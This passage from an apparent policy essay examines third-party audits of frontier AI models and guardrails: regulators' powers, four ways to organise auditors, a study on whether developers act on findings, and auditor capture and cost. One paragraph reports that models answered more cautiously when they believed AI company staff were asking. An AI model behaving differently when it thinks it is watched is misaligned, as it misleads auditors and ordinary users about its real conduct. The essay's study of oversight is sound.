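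A company that doesn't sign can try to show compliance another way, so the Act doesn't require every company to use an outside evaluator. For this reason, Cooley groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws as rules that rely mainly on developers' own assessments.

Unlike the American states under these laws, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access to the model. A company negotiating with an evaluator therefore has to consider that a regulator might later run its own test. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the limit would be $300 million, a hundred times the maximum for a repeated violation in Illinois.

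### Four ways to organise the checking

These rules all allow different kinds of auditor. In the simplest arrangement, which the accord and the Illinois law provide for, the company picks and pays the auditor. Accreditation adds an outside body that inspects the auditor's competence and methods. A shared industry body could take the choice of tester away from individual companies, and a government institute could do the testing at public expense.

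| Checker | Who controls the test | Who bears the cost | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company | The company chooses the auditor and negotiates the scope | The company | They can buy a cheap, narrow audit, but customers may not trust it |
| Accredited private auditor | The company still chooses the auditor, who must follow set standards | The company, including the cost of accreditation | A fixed price takes a larger share of their revenue |
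| Industry standards body | The body, which its largest members may dominate | Members, through fees | They may have to meet standards written for much larger firms |
| Government institute | Public officials, if the company grants access | Taxpayers, plus the company's staff time | They pay no audit fee, but the institute may only have time for the largest developers |

Desai describes an accredited service already offered jointly by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that develops standards and insurance for AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants assess a company's controls over matters such as security, with certification under the AIUC-1 standard. The certification includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeating the tests is useful because a vendor can change a guardrail without telling anyone. An accountant's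 examination may also find that nobody reads a monitor's alarms, which test prompts would not reveal. But the vendor still chooses which product to submit, so a deployer can learn little from a certificate for one agent about the vendor's others.

Desai warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller developers. If an audit cost $500,000, it would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold and 5% for a company with $10 million in revenue. Scaling audits to the risk would help. A small vendor whose guard model reads customer-service messages could publish its test data and results, as developers of open benchmarks do, without paying for months of on-site auditing.

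Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the industry body in a July 2026 essay. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that he wants it to be led by the United States and similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. Most brokers have to join it and pay its fees, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. In September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body like the one Hassabis proposed.

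An AI body with the same powers could assign testers, so that a company could no longer dismiss strict ones. A voluntary version would be much weaker, because a company that disliked a result could leave. Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong incentive to find weaknesses, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them, and they would see each other's unreleased products.

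Government testing gives vendors the least control over the criteria, but it can leave the public with very little information. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for these reviews is voluntary and confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to publish it. Officials could publish it without revealing attack methods, because readers mainly need to know which models the government tests, for which risks, and what it does when a model fails.

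Congress also has proposals that would go beyond voluntary access. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to have outside evaluators embedded in their work, though a company can support an audit law and still want a say in its definitions. A separate discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, but as a draft it imposes no duties.

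### Whether companies act on outside findings

An audit can find a real weakness without anyone repairing it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for signs that weaknesses found in evaluations had been repaired. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

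The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the developer had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

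They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also traced 40 of the 211 adverse findings into public policy, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because it would count a company as not responding if it quietly repaired its filter after reading a report, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. Companies sometimes have good reasons for this. Announcing which attack a new filter stops can lead attackers to try close variations, and an engineer at the company may have found the same flaw before the evaluator did. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%.

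The sample may also differ from outside testing in general because it contains only published reports, while companies receive the results of much government testing and some private assessments in confidence. Companies might respond more readily to testers they invited, or less readily without the pressure of a public report. One report can also contain several related findings, so a company's silence about a single weakness could count more than once.

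Other errors would make the record look better than it is. The study's definition requires a documented measure, but a company can document a new safeguard that doesn't work. Someone would have to retest the model to find out, ideally with prompts the company had not seen. The study is therefore strong evidence that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted on a finding, but much weaker evidence that companies usually do nothing.

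The co-authors compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, similarly told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix deficiencies. A modest first step would be a public register in which a company must answer each serious finding by a deadline. It could accept the finding, dispute it or say that it is delaying its explanation of the repair for security reasons.

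### Lenient auditors and borrowed credibility

When companies can choose their auditors, auditors who pass everyone have a commercial advantage. The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The case is less reassuring than the group suggests, because investors had already relied on those accounts by the time Andersen collapsed. A register could reduce the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors to companies, or by publishing how often each auditor finds a serious problem. An auditor that finds no serious problems at 30 companies might be lucky or lenient, and another auditor could repeat a few of the tests to find out.

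Narrow audits can mislead customers even when every sentence in the report is accurate. Desai warns that people may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. The Illinois report could cause this mistake, since a company could print "substantially complied" in a sales brochure for a product that the auditor never attacked. A bank choosing a chatbot should ask which guardrails the auditor tested, in which version, and which risks it left out. A review of how the company manages catastrophic risks would not show how often the bank's customers will see harmful answers.

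The people who write the standards often come from the industry that has to meet them. The accord's six signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and vendors already contribute to guidance for buyers of guardrails. The field is also small. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, another works at Transluce and a third has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. A member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all these moves. Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave few people who understand the systems, but standards bodies could reserve seats for deployers, academics and consumer groups, and publish the drafts with members' objections.

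Close contact with a company's staff can also soften an auditor's judgement, even without payment. Chiodo imagines auditors who have a desk and a badge, enjoy the Friday drinks, and so find it harder to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

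A model's answers may also depend on who it thinks is asking. Transluce reported in August 2026 that models gave slightly more cautious answers, on average, when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees. An auditor who works only through staff accounts could therefore overestimate how careful the model is with ordinary users. The auditor could check for this by repeating some of the tests through a customer's account.

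### Leaks, cost and delay

Every additional auditor is another way for a model's weights, an unreleased product or a working attack to leak. The Illinois rule that lets companies require documents to be read on site is a sensible precaution. It suits guardrail testing less well, because a tester needs to keep prompts and answers to recalculate the scores. The company could store these records under the auditor's control, with a hash to show that nobody had altered them.

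Redaction protects secrets too, but Edwards expects it to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", which strengthens the case for an outside arbitrator.

Good auditors are scarce, which raises the cost of audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody else can examine that part of the work. A company with hundreds of specialists could pay for such a team, but smaller companies, and perhaps some government institutes, could not. Requiring many audits before there are enough qualified auditors would tend to make the audits superficial.

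Audits can also delay a release, and how much harm the delay does depends on the product. It may be worthwhile to wait a month for outsiders to test a much more capable model, but waiting that long to install a filter that stops a newly discovered attack would leave users exposed. Any approval rule should therefore exempt urgent repairs and require someone to test them afterwards. The Illinois law avoids delaying releases because its audit is annual and isn't tied to product launches. However, by the time the company publishes a report, it may have replaced the filter that the auditor examined, and a deployer would need newer test results to know how the current one performs.
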